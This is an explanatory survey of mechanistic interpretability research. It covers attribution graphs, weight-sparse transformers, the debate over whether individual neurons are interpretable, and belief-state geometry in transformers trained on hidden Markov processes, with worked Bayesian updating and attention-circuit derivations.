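A feature node is one feature active at one token. Other nodes stand for the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the error terms. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain what produced the error. If error nodes carry much of the influence, the graph is a poor explanation, even when the rest of it looks sensible.

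A raw graph is too large to read. The researchers prune it by working back from the output and keeping the nodes and edges that influence it most. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so they also group similar features by hand. The result is only a hypothesis about Haiku, since the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in Haiku and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

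Their simplest example is a prompt that takes two steps to complete, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Both groups feed features that favour saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

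The Jacobian lens might well show "Texas" in the model's middle layers on such a prompt. An attribution graph also shows which words produced "Texas", what it feeds into, and the shortcut, none of which a list of intermediate concepts would reveal.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only part of what the model does. One reason is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show information moving from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these to the graphs. The same month it published a toy model of how a transcoder can go wrong by matching an MLP's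 output while computing it in a different way. A later study of how Claude counts the characters in a line combined circuit tracing with an analysis of the representation's geometry.

### Training for small circuits

OpenAI tried changing the model instead of the interpretability tools. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple coding tasks, they searched for the fewest nodes that could still do the task to a fixed standard, replacing every other node with its average value.

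The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. It uses five channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, two MLP neurons, and one attention head with a single query-key channel and a single value channel. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other tells the two kinds apart. The head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. Researchers can check every step by reading the weights, which is close to the ideal of circuit research.

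The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They report early attempts to link sparse models to existing dense ones, but for now the method mostly explains models built only to be interpreted.

### Reading neurons directly

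Transcoders and sparse training both address the problem that single neurons in ordinary models look unreadable. Several groups now dispute that they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. The larger public argument began in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay from the AI startup Goodfire. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence that had turned the field away from neurons.

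The most famous evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It seemed to store two unrelated things, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the essay, adds that fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects push its activation in the opposite direction.

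These two directions are the neuron's poles. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from its input, so it can be positive or negative. A negative activation writes the neuron's output vector with its sign reversed. Each sign can therefore have a different function, and the Goodfire researchers examine the signs separately. This is more lenient than counting whole neurons, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one per sign, counts as two clean poles.

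In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as a single job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines has several related jobs if the threshold is low, but only one if it is high. Similarly, two closely related idioms in different languages could count as one job or two. In the small samples Cammarata studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

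The main dispute is about why a neuron responds to several things. If models pack unrelated concepts together to save space, the combination is arbitrary and there is nothing to learn from it. Cammarata proposes that neurons instead build on what they already detect and come to respond to related things during training, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who examines the neuron only after training, these responses look like a random mixture.

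If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network short of neurons should start combining unrelated features. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata tested this by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but responded to broader features. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles. This is good evidence that the layer does not combine features arbitrarily, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts.

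The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports tests on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The simulation is the more demanding test, because random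 text is easy to tell apart from passages that activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Outside researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

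In the most detailed reply so far to the companion paper's sparsity result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) point out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. They also measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone with a perfect label for every neuron could therefore still face hundreds of thousands of active ones at each token, although this does not make any single neuron harder to read. They have yet to publish their test of the 90% figure.

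The choice of texts is a further worry. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used, and would like to see the tests repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

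Research from outside Goodfire supports some of its case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron could still contribute many unrelated concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. This partly answers the question about combinations, because it suggests that facts are spread across many neurons that people can interpret.

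### Where the labels come from

The main objection to starting from circuits is that the nodes need labels for what they carry, and those labels come from the concept level. In GPT-2 small, head 8.6 affects the queries of head 9.9, but this only becomes an explanation when we add that head 8.6 is passing on the position of a repeated name. Wang and colleagues had to distinguish "name" from "position" before they could write sentences that changed one without the other. Attribution graphs depend even more heavily on labels. The label "Texas", for example, is a researcher's summary of the texts that activate some features, and if that summary were wrong, the graph would be easy to read but false.

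Circuit researchers can reply that a label inside a circuit faces more tests, because it must fit both what the node receives from earlier parts and what later parts do with its output. For example, researchers already knew that induction heads copy whatever followed a token the last time it appeared. In a GPT-2 small circuit, later heads use them to find where a name occurred, and relying on the old label would have hidden this. Tigges and colleagues apply the same idea by first defining a neuron's role through the neurons that drive it and those that use its output, then asking whether the texts that activate it share a theme.

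Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on the texts that activate the neuron never mentions "John". Looking at the neuron's output corrects the label, but they read that output with the J-lens, itself a concept-level tool. Tracing connections can show that a label is wrong, but someone still has to propose a better one.

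## The case for starting from belief states

In both concept-level and circuit-level work, researchers have to propose what an activation stands for. The belief-state approach derives this proposal mathematically. If researchers know the process that generates a stream of tokens, they can calculate, before training a model, what a good predictor of the stream must keep track of. This gives them an exact quantity for every possible context, which they can then look for in the activations.

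The theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of chaos theory and studies the limits of prediction. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, applied it to transformers with several colleagues and founded the research organisation Simplex to develop it.

### What a predictor needs from the past

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a visible token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with an HMM that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. This HMM has three states, one before each of these tokens.

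Suppose an observer knows these rules, starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1. This is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came up 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should assign probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0 coming next. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, and from then on the observer always knows the hidden state. The belief state is the observer's probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

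For larger HMMs it helps to have a general rule. Each token x has a matrix T(x). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after token x is

b′ = b · T(x) / (sum of the entries of b · T(x))

For each state, multiplying by the matrix adds up the probabilities of all the ways the process could have emitted x and ended in that state. Dividing these totals by their sum makes them add up to one. The sum is the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it. This calculation applies Bayes' rule one token at a time.

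An optimal predictor needs nothing else from the past. Once the process is in a particular state, its future doesn't depend on how it got there, so

P(future | past) = Σ P(state | past) · P(future | state), over all states

The past appears on the right-hand side only through the belief. If two contexts lead to the same belief, they lead to the same predictions about every continuation, and a predictor can discard the difference between them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define a belief state without an HMM, as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does.

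It is less obvious that a model trained only to predict the next token needs the whole belief, because different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. In the repeating example, an observer who has seen "01" knows that a random bit comes next. An observer who has seen "10" knows that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both observers should give 0 and 1 a 50% chance each. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that treats the two contexts as the same will therefore predict the next token just as well, but the following token less well.

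In Filan's interview, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers argues that any system that predicts the next token as well as possible at every step must keep all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. He cites a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Jim Crutchfield.

This result applies most directly to recurrent networks, which read each token once and carry a summary forward. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so it could in principle compute what it needs when it needs it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hypothesize that a well-trained transformer holds the full belief at each position, somewhere across its layers. The theory also doesn't specify the format, so a model could store its beliefs in a form that no linear probe can read.

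### Belief updating in the Mess3 process

The standard test case is an HMM called Mess3, with three hidden states (A, B and C) and three tokens (0, 1 and 2). The most likely token is 0 in state A, 1 in B and 2 in C. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the most likely token for the state it is now in with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

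Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) use x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. With these values, the process stays in its state 70% of the time and emits the favoured token 60% of the time. The probability of staying in C and emitting a 2 is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The same kind of multiplication gives every entry in the matrices for tokens 2 and 1:

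| From state | Token 2, to A | Token 2, to B | Token 2, to C | Token 1, to A | Token 1, to B | Token 1, to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Before seeing any tokens, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 2. Multiplying by the matrix for token 2 amounts to adding up each column and dividing by three, which gives 0.067 for A, 0.067 for B and 0.2 for C. These add up to 1/3, the probability of seeing a 2. Dividing by 1/3 gives the new belief:

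(0.20, 0.20, 0.60)

Now suppose the next token is 1. The entry for B is 0.20 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.156. The entries for A and C are 0.052 and 0.096, and the total is 0.304. Dividing by the total gives about

(0.17, 0.51, 0.32)

So B is now the most likely state, but the observer still gives C more weight than A because of the earlier 2. The order of the tokens matters, since the probabilities for B and C would be swapped if the 1 had come before the 2. The observer also never becomes certain of the state. Even in a long run of 1s, the probability of B levels off at about 0.82, because the process may have just moved to another state and emitted a less likely token.

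### Why the beliefs form a fractal

A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle called the probability simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents the uniform starting belief. For four states the simplex is a tetrahedron, and for more states it has more dimensions. The points for all possible contexts make up the belief-state geometry.

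Each token moves every point in the triangle in a fixed way. Token 2 maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, slightly distorted one towards corner C. Whatever the observer thought before, a 2 leaves the probability of C at 0.35 or more. Tokens 0 and 1 do the same towards A and B. So the last token in a context determines which of three smaller triangles the belief is in. The token before that determines which of three still smaller triangles it is in, and so on back through the context. If S is the set of beliefs that observers can reach in the long run, and f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the three maps, then

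S = f₀(S) ∪ f₁(S) ∪ f₂(S)

S consists of three shrunken copies of itself, which makes it a fractal. With the values used here the copies overlap a little.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) explain this in *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* by comparing it to a "chaos game", a method for drawing fractals. A computer starts with any point, picks one of several shrinking maps at random, uses it to move the point, and repeats. The recorded points soon fill in the fractal. An observer of Mess3 updates their beliefs in the same way, with each token determining which map is applied.

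The belief states of an HMM do not always form a fractal. Riechers says in the interview that one can usually tell in advance by checking whether the current state and the next token determine the next state. In the example that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, they do, and the observer eventually becomes certain of the state, cycling through three beliefs. In Mess3 they do not, so uncertainty returns at every step. Predicting its data perfectly requires distinguishing infinitely many beliefs, even though three hidden states are enough to generate the data.

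### Finding the triangle in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, using x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. With these values the process changes state less often and the tokens are more informative. The model had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a context of ten tokens. It received only the tokens as input, and its only task was to predict the next one.

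The researchers then ran the trained model on all possible inputs and saved the final activation a at each position. For each context, they calculated the correct belief b from the update rule. They used ordinary linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c that make

W · a + c

as close as possible to b on average. This is a linear probe, except that its labels come from the theory rather than from a person's judgement. When they plotted the probe's outputs in the triangle, the points formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

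A regression with 64 inputs could find spurious patterns, so the researchers ran several checks. They fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was similar. They also shuffled the beliefs, pairing each context with the belief from another. A probe that could produce the fractal from any activations should still have done so, but this one mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at different stages of training. The fractal was missing at the start and became clearer as the model's predictions improved.

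Wentworth and Lorell find it unsurprising, in a sense, that the fractal appears in the activations. Any system that correctly tracks the probabilities of the three states will produce the fractal, because it follows from the update rule. They are surprised instead that the probabilities form a fractal at all. The experiment shows that the model holds those probabilities in a form that a linear probe can read. The fractal is still a useful check, since a model that only roughly tracked the most likely state would not reproduce its finer detail.

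### The objection from next-token prediction

In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, if the observer gives probability b to the state that favours a token, the probability that this token comes next is

P(token) = 0.26 + 0.22 · b

After the first 2 in the worked example, the probability of state B was 0.20. The formula then gives token 1 a probability of 0.304, which matches the total in the second update. Subtracting 0.26 from each of the three next-token probabilities and dividing by 0.22 recovers the belief exactly.

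For other values of x and α, the number that multiplies b is (3α − 1)(1 − 3x)/2, which is zero only if α or x equals 1/3. When α is 1/3, every state emits all three tokens equally often, so the tokens carry no information about the state. When x is 1/3, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so knowing the current state doesn't help to predict anything. For all other values, the map is invertible.

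In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state, which considerably weakens the result. A model that predicts the next token well must encode those probabilities in its final activations, because its last matrix computes them from there. The fractal could therefore appear in any good predictor, including one that keeps no information about the future beyond the next token.

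There is a partial reply to this objection. The last matrix produces logits, which correspond to the logarithms of the probabilities, so good prediction guarantees only a bent version of the triangle. With the values that Shai and colleagues used, next-token probabilities can range from about 0.11 to 0.77, and the logarithm curves noticeably over that range. The objection therefore does not quite account for a nearly undistorted triangle, but the shape alone does not show that the model represents anything beyond the next-token probabilities.

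### The XOR process as a harder test

Separating the two explanations requires a process in which different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues used Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. The XOR is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The HMM has five states: one before the first bit, two after it (one for each value), and two after the second bit, when the next token is already fixed.

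In three of the five states, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so someone predicting only the next token has no reason to tell these states apart. But whether the first bit was 0 or 1 affects the XOR two steps later. An observer who starts at an unknown point also has to work out where in the cycle the process is, by checking which bits could be the XOR of the two before them. The observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state, which lie in a four-dimensional simplex.

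The researchers trained a transformer of the same design on RRXOR and repeated the regression. The probe failed on each layer taken separately, including the final one. It succeeded only when they joined the activations from all the layers into one vector.

They then measured the distance between each pair of beliefs as the model represents them. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched those between the next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). In Mess3, both comparisons had given a good match, as one would expect from the objection. The RRXOR model therefore keeps distinctions that it does not need for its next prediction.

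The theory also explains why the final layer lacks them. No attention head comes after the final layer, so later positions can't use anything the model stores there. The layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so it can lose all other distinctions without making any prediction worse. Shai says in Filan's interview that the team wasn't looking for this result and saw only afterwards that the theory accounts for it.

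The result leaves doubt about what the model represents. Joining four layers gives the regression four times as many numbers, and the held-out and shuffling tests in the paper are for Mess3. Traces of recent tokens alone could hardly produce such a good fit, because finding one's place in the cycle requires comparing bits with their XOR, which is not a linear function of the bits. So the model must have done some of the computation. But a belief spread over several layers might not be a single representation that any later part of the model reads. It could instead be a set of partial results that happen to add up to the belief when a researcher combines them.

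That transformers represent beliefs linearly is a separate empirical finding. In 2024, a participant in a research hackathon set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one. When Filan asked about this, Shai said he had no good explanation for it.

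### Beliefs about which source is speaking

The theory makes predictions about behaviour as well as activations. Simplex (2025) describes some of them in a progress report. A language model's training data mixes many sources, such as Wikipedia articles, Reddit threads and Python code. A good predictor has to infer which source the text comes from and what state that source is in, so its belief covers both.

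Simplex tested a minimal version with 29 coins, whose chances of heads run in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30. Each training sequence comes from one coin, and the model isn't told which. Suppose the coin is fair. Before the first toss, the best prediction is 50% heads. If the first toss is heads, coins that favour heads become more likely, and the best prediction for the next toss rises to about 66%, which is less accurate for a fair coin. On this coin, an optimal predictor should therefore get worse at first and recover only as evidence for the fair coin builds up. Simplex also found this temporary rise in loss in trained models.

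The belief-state calculation shows that the rise is the best possible response, given the mixture of coins the model was trained on. Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour on fair coins might mistake it for a flaw in training.

### Factored beliefs

The belief states of realistic text are far too large for any model to represent in full. When the data comes from a process with three or five hidden states, a model can give nearly every state its own dimension. For a board game or a natural language, the belief simplex would have many more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model must compress its belief state somehow.

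One possibility is that models divide the world into parts. Suppose the data comes from several smaller processes, or factors, running side by side. A joint representation gives a probability to every combination of their states. A factored representation keeps a separate belief about each factor. If factor n has d_n states, the numbers of dimensions are

joint: d₁ · d₂ · … · d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

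Ten factors with three states each need 59,048 dimensions in the joint form and 20 in the factored form.

Factoring a belief state loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that each token updates the belief about each factor separately. The probability of any combination of states is then the product of the separate probabilities. Otherwise, the separate beliefs omit the correlations between factors, and predictions get worse.

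In *Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which form transformers learn. They combined five factors: three Mess3 processes and two "Bloch Walks", which are generalised HMMs whose state is a point in a three-dimensional space but not a list of probabilities over hidden states. At each step, every factor produced a sub-token, and each combination of five sub-tokens was numbered as one of 432 tokens. The model saw only these numbers, and nothing in the data indicated that token 347, say, stood for five sub-tokens.

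A joint representation of these factors varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. The researchers counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the model's activations. The theory predicts a count of 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint form, which is lower than 242 because the beliefs vary only slightly in many directions. The count was about 100 in an untrained model. During training it fell sharply and settled at 11.

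The main experiments used a residual stream of 120 dimensions, which is too small to hold the full joint form. A larger model with 480 dimensions, which could hold either form, is therefore a more informative test, and it gave similar results.

The researchers also checked whether each factor has its own subspace. They varied the sub-tokens of one factor while keeping the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. If the five sets of directions are at right angles, their dimensions should add up to the dimension of the space they span together. They added up to 14, compared with 12 for the combined space, so the subspaces overlapped slightly. Even the token embeddings, before the first layer, had a separate part for each factor.

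These results are less decisive on the older question of whether models track beliefs beyond the next token. The paper notes that in all five factors, as in Mess3 alone, the belief and the next sub-token probabilities determine each other. The experiment tests how a model arranges this information, but the invertibility objection applies as much as before.

The way a transformer produces its output may also favour factoring here. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A residual stream that adds up five separate parts is well suited to computing this sum.

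The next experiment removes this convenient structure by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so a token that fits the belief about one factor is more likely to be genuine, and is therefore stronger evidence about the other factors. This makes the beliefs about the factors correlated, so a factored representation now loses accuracy. Yet at every noise level, the models' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With 20% random tokens, they stayed close to that number. At higher noise levels, they gradually expanded, and the models recovered some of the accuracy they had lost by factoring.

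Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring. In support of this, the models went through a factored stage even when they later left it. But they may simply learn whatever is easiest first. Either way, interpretability researchers could study one small subspace at a time. Recurrent networks of some sizes showed the same tendency, but others showed it less clearly, so the architecture may matter.

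### Between concepts and circuits

Belief states appear to combine features of conceptual and mechanistic interpretability. Like a concept, a belief state is an abstract quantity with a clear meaning, and researchers can look for it without first working out the network's mechanism. It also has an exact rule for how it changes with each token, which a concept such as sentiment lacks, and researchers can look for that rule in the mechanism.

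Starting from belief states also partly answers the complaint that concept-level researchers choose their own labels. In a game like Othello, the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so the theory implies that a good predictor of moves must keep track of the board. Shai and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the board representation in Othello-GPT. The theory does not explain why the first linear probes failed, because it specifies which information the model needs but not the format. Labelling pieces as black or white carries the same information as labelling them as the current player's or the opponent's, as long as one knows whose turn it is.

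The same limitation affects the geometry. Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, and each has its own belief states. Shai and colleagues expect models to learn the belief states of the smallest one. Simplex has since found that this expectation has to include generalised HMMs, which borrow mathematics from quantum theory. Some processes would need infinitely many states as an ordinary HMM but only a few dimensions as a generalised one. Networks trained on data from these processes represented the smaller, generalised version. Its states are not probabilities of anything in particular, which makes them harder to interpret as beliefs.

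The belief-state results also conflict with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Simplex argues assume that a network with enough room would give every feature its own direction at right angles to the rest. The Mess3 model had plenty of room, but its activations still filled a triangle in which nearby points mean similar predictions. The angles between the activations are part of what the model represents, whereas the superposition account treats such overlaps as an unwanted result of limited space. However, Shai does not equate belief states with features, and suggests in the interview that features may be the pieces from which a network builds its beliefs.

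The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows the HMM behind ordinary text. In the experiments so far, researchers designed the process themselves, so they could calculate every correct belief. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves a little closer to real data by hiding a known variable in natural-looking documents. Wentworth and Lorell instead suggest searching a model's activations for sets that contain copies of themselves, then inferring from these which hidden variables the model tracks. They admit this is a long way off. Even in the toy model, the fractal is noisy enough that it would be hard to spot without knowing what to look for.

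The update rule describes how the belief has to change, but not how the model computes that change, because any correct method of prediction would satisfy the rule. Similarly, 47 + 35 is 82 whether a model carries digits or turns a dial. Shai and colleagues say explicitly that their 2024 experiments did not test whether the model contains a circuit for Bayesian updating. They read the activations without changing them, so they also did not show whether the model uses the beliefs that the probe finds.

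Bayes' rule takes the tokens one at a time, and each update depends on the last. An attention head adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once, so a single head cannot apply the rule in this sequential form. Piotrowski and colleagues investigated what attention computes instead.

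## Joining belief states and circuits in a small transformer

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate single-layer transformer on each of many versions of Mess3, varying how often the hidden state changes (x) and how strongly each state favours its own token (α). They then ran each model on every possible input of up to ten tokens and saved the residual stream after attention and after the MLP.

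To see how the activations were arranged, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Unlike a linear probe, which is fitted to the correct beliefs, PCA doesn't use them, so it cannot be tuned to reproduce them. However, the researchers sometimes rotated the resulting picture slightly to line it up with the theory.

After the MLP, the activations formed the fractal that Bayes' rule predicts, as Shai and colleagues had found. After attention but before the MLP, they formed a clearly different fractal, which attention must have produced through some computation other than Bayesian updating.

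### Deriving the constrained update

In the first layer, the vector at a position holds only the token there and its place in the sequence, so what an attention head copies from that position cannot depend on any other token. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what belief an observer could form under this restriction, if it had to add up one contribution from each token, each computed without using the others.

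Their answer starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing. This is the stationary distribution π, the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run, which in Mess3 is 1/3 for each. The observer then adds one correction per token, worked out as if that token were the only one seen:

constrained belief = π + Σ [P(state now | token at s) − π], over all positions s up to now

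With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, as in the earlier example, a 2 seen on its own gives the belief (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) about states A, B and C at that moment. Subtracting 1/3 from each number gives the correction (−0.133, −0.133, +0.267).

If the token lies further back, the process may have changed state since. Suppose the probability of C exceeds 1/3 by an amount e, so that A and B together fall short by e. At the next step, C keeps a share 1 − 2x of its own probability and receives a share x of the others', so its excess becomes

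(1 − 2x) · e − x · e = (1 − 3x) · e

The same holds for the other states. Each step of distance therefore multiplies the whole correction by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 here. A token three steps back contributes about a sixth as much as the current one, and a token ten steps back contributes almost nothing.

For the tokens 2, 1, the calculation is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
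| Correction for the current token, 1 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Correction for the earlier token, 2, times 0.55 | −0.073 | −0.073 | +0.147 |
| Constrained belief | 0.127 | 0.527 | 0.347 |
| Bayesian belief | 0.171 | 0.513 | 0.316 |

The result is about (0.13, 0.53, 0.35), compared with (0.17, 0.51, 0.32) from Bayes' rule. The two are close after two tokens, but the gap can grow. The constrained update counts every token's evidence in full, even when an earlier token has already supplied much of it. In a long run of 1s, it raises the probability of B to 0.93, whereas Bayes' rule levels off at 0.82.

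The paper's main text also gives a version of the formula that rescales each row of a token's matrix to add up to one. This version is not quite equivalent, since a single 2 would give (0.24, 0.24, 0.52). In Mess3, the rescaling only shortens all the corrections by the same factor, so their directions and rate of decay stay the same.

Piotrowski and colleagues assumed that the attention layer computes the constrained update, up to a linear map from the residual stream to the plane of the triangle. They then worked out what the model's weights and activations would have to look like if this were true. The derivation of the update does not prove that training will find it, or that it is the best belief one can build from separate contributions.

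### What the weights should look like

Write A(t,s) for the attention that position t pays to position s, and v(s) for the output-value vector at s, the vector that the head copies from there. If attention computes the constrained update, then for every earlier position s

A(t,s) · v(s) = (1 − 3x)^(t−s) · (correction for the token at s)

On the left-hand side, only the attention weight depends on t. So each time the reading position moves one step further from s, the attention paid to s must be multiplied by 1 − 3x. For example, if position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.25, position 4 should give it 0.14 and position 5 should give it 0.08. These weights should not depend on what the tokens are.

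In the model trained with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, attention decayed exponentially at close to the predicted rate and, also as predicted, hardly depended on the tokens. An attention head can easily learn to favour some tokens over others, so the result could have been quite different.

The equation also constrains the output-value vectors. Vectors for the same token should be parallel, and each of the three tokens should have vectors pointing towards a different corner of the triangle. The trained model's vectors did form three clusters at the corners of a triangle. Each vector's length should also be inversely proportional to the attention it receives from the next position. Position 2 can attend to only two positions, so it gives position 1 an unusually large weight. The vector at position 1 should therefore be shorter, and in the trained model it was.

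The current token needs separate treatment because its embedding is already in the residual stream before the head adds anything. The embedding and the head's attention to the current position must together supply the full correction, so the embedding must be parallel to the output-value vector. If the exponential decay also holds for a token's attention to itself, the head supplies the whole correction and the embedding adds nothing. In the trained model, the embeddings were parallel to the output-value vectors and close to the centre of the triangle.

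The prediction failed for the embeddings at the first two positions. They lay along the predicted line but pointed in the opposite direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

One can picture the head's computation on an input such as 01120 as a sum of arrows in the triangle. Each token adds an arrow towards its own corner, and the arrows are shorter for older tokens. Plotting the sum for every possible input produces the intermediate fractal.

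Without the theory, a researcher who examined this head could have found its decaying attention and its three output-value directions, but could not have explained the decay rate. The theory derives that rate from how often the process changes state. Similarly, a probe for the Bayesian belief would have fitted the intermediate activations imperfectly, without showing that they follow a different rule.

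### Why some processes need a second head

The factor 1 − 3x is negative when x is above 1/3. At x = 0.5, the process changes state at every step. Seeing a 1 suggests that the process is in B now, so it will probably be in another state at the next step. If α is still 0.6, the correction to the probability of B is +0.267 when the token appears, −0.133 one step later and +0.067 one step after that.

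A single head cannot produce these alternating signs because its attention weights are never negative, so it can shrink a token's vector but cannot reverse it. Two heads can produce them if their output-value vectors point in opposite directions, with one head dominating at even distances and the other at odd distances.

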